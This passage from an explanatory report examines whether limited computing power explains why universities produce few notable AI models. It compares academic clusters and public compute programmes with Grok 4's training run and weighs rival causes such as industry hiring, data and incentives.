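Academics could close the gap by renting computing power, and most of the chips now belong to companies with large cloud businesses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But few academics rent much. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Respondents typically had one to eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used for AI, for days or sometimes weeks at a time. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample was small and the team recruited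 it through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth in April 2024.

An earlier survey of language-processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found similar results. Of the participants, 62% had access to fewer than eight GPUs, while 6.6% had access to more than 100 each and together accounted for 85.6% of all the GPUs reported. The survey also included people in industry. Researchers at small companies reported some of the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, which suggests that the effect of a shortage depends on the kind of work.

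Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long training takes on academic hardware. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. With efficient settings, four A100s (a data-centre chip from Nvidia) would need 18 days. A well-equipped academic group can therefore train a small language model from scratch, but the 6.9-billion-parameter version would occupy the same four chips for 170 days.

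### A university cluster and a leading training run

Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions in New York State, runs a $40 million machine called Beta. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) describes it as the most powerful academic research computer in the United States. Empire AI says Beta has 288 Blackwell GPUs, which UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta* identifies as Nvidia's B200 model.

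For comparison, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which made it the largest known training run in Epoch AI's records as of July 2026. Beta would need decades to do the same amount of computation:

- **Peak speed:** NVIDIA lists 360 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack of 72 such GPUs, at 8-bit precision and without a shortcut that skips zeros. Beta has the equivalent of four racks, so its peak is 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
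- **Utilisation:** At 40% of peak, the figure that Pilz and colleagues assume for large runs, Beta would manage about 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second.
- **Time:** 5 × 10^26 divided by 5.8 × 10^17 is about 8.7 × 10^8 seconds, or 27 years. At 16-bit precision, which halves the speed, it would be about 55 years.

Chip-hours provide a check on the 27-year estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. By the 8-bit conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Beta is equivalent to about 728 H100s and would need 39 years. This is longer because the estimates for Grok 4 imply that its chips ran at about 29% of their 8-bit peak. xAI trained Grok 4 on its Colossus supercomputer, which had 200,000 chips by March 2025. Using all of them full time, the training would have taken about 51 days. Epoch AI warns that its inputs rest largely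 on vague public statements from xAI, but an error of a factor of two would not change the conclusion.

Making a notable model takes much less compute than matching the largest run, however. Llama 2-70B, for example, took up to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which Beta could supply in about 17 days at the same 40% utilisation. But research projects have to share Beta, and more than 300 were already waiting to use it in August 2026. If 300 projects shared it equally, each would get about 6 × 10^22 FLOP a year and would need 14 years to train Llama 2-70B. A university consortium can therefore own enough compute to train a notable language model without any of its research groups having enough to do so.

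Public programmes have the same difficulty. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing, data and training from government and company partners. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is becoming permanent, GovExec (2026) reports. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme. NSF also announced that one partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, had pledged a million H100-hours. This is a generous gift to academic research, but it equals only 0.4% of the H100-hours used to train Grok 4.

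*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource and plans to make it twenty times larger by 2030. Universities share the resource with companies and public bodies. Switzerland's plan is large for a country of its size. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that it involved 10,000 H100s for the country's universities, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in just under three years if nobody else used them.

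The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Empire AI's permanent centre, once due in 2026, is now due by the end of 2027. If the doubling continues at that pace, the largest centre's capacity will more than triple during a year's delay.

### Rival explanations

Companies have also hired many of the people who would otherwise train models at universities. Ahmed and colleagues found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI faculty rose eightfold after 2006. The timing of this hiring fits the shift at least as well as the hardware figures do. But better hardware may be one reason researchers leave, so hiring is only partly a separate cause.

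Large models also need engineers. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that big clusters require dedicated staff, while a PhD project is often the work of one person or a small team. More chips alone would not enable such a team to run thousands of them together.

Proprietary data is a weaker explanation for the original shift. Companies have long collected data from their users, which helps with some kinds of model, but developers of language models have relied heavily on public text from the web. Stanford HAI describes companies turning to private sources more recently as good public text becomes scarce, citing Amazon's licensing of *New York Times* articles in May 2025. This move to private sources came too late to explain why academia lost its lead in the 2010s, although it may make a recovery harder.

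Product incentives are hard to separate from compute because one leads to the other. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better machines, which produce more capable models, which attract users and further investment. A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run because it hopes to earn the money back, but a university has no comparable way to recover the cost. If incentives are the underlying cause, more hardware would increase academic output only where researchers also had a reason to train large models.

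Academics may also prefer questions that need no new large model. Many study or adapt a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained on a large body of data. One such model is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT-family models at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the total.

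Aitken and colleagues give a broader picture, based on 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a major conference on language processing. They counted a paper as industry if even one author worked for a company:

| Papers that | Academia (50 papers) | Industry (44 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| used a pretrained model | 43 | 38 |
| introduced a new pretrained model | 2 | 5 |
| reported the best result yet on a benchmark | 18 | 16 |
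| analysed or interpreted existing work | 11 | 5 |

The six remaining papers had nonprofit authors. Academics and company researchers each relied on pretrained models in 86% of their papers, so using one does not by itself show that a laboratory has few resources. Academics did more analysis and introduced fewer new models, but there were too few papers to tell much about the size of the difference. They also set benchmark records about as often as company researchers did. Many of these papers presumably adapted an existing model, which could set a record without adding a large academic model to Epoch AI's list.

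The surveys suggest that this division of labour is only partly voluntary. In the 2023 survey, 57.4% of participants had been unable to run some experiments for lack of computing resources, while 36.2% reported no shortage. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded from their respondents' dissatisfaction that most would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware. Only 17% of these respondents were pretraining models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, describes how some academics get access to larger machines through joint projects and internships at companies such as Google and Meta. A model made this way may well be counted as a collaboration or as industry, so the compute gap can lower the academic count even when academics take part.

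Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry, and that government-sponsored laboratories in China received unusual levels of funding and compute. This is some evidence for the compute explanation, but these laboratories also had money for staff and a mandate to build large models.

### A small model from a nonprofit

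A common objection to the compute explanation is that careful work can replace scale. In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI compares Grok 4 with OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a language model from the nonprofit laboratory Ai2. OLMo has about 32 billion parameters and Grok 4 has about 3 trillion, over 90 times as many. Stanford HAI says the two models perform comparably on several benchmarks and attributes OLMo's performance to Ai2's removal of duplicate text and careful selection of training data.

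On AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition and the one benchmark that the AI Index charts, OLMo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so OLMo 3 got three times as many answers wrong. Its score is still impressive for a model of its size, but "comparable" somewhat overstates how close the two results are.

OLMo also takes a lot of compute by university standards. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 2-70B, would need about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. All of Beta could supply that in about eight days, but a project with an equal share of the machine would need more than six years. Ai2 is also a dedicated AI laboratory with full-time researchers and engineers, and can concentrate its resources on a few models. Its success is good evidence that an organisation without a commercial product can build a strong model at far below the largest scale. A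 university department would need similar staff and sustained access to hardware to do the same.

### Whether any study separates the causes

None of these studies separates the effect of compute from the effects of hiring, data, incentives and research choices. Besiroglu and colleagues come closest by comparing 25 fields of machine learning across about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. Where compute-related words in abstracts rose by 10%, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. The association was stronger in language modelling, at 2.76%. But language modelling and machine translation also had obvious commercial uses, so companies might have moved into these fields even if the work had stayed cheap.

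Oversubscribed public compute programmes could provide a better test. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one. Both groups would have similar skills and ambitions, so a later difference in the models they produced would be much easier to attribute to compute. Notable academic models are so rare that the study would have to count something more common, such as all newly trained models or benchmark records.
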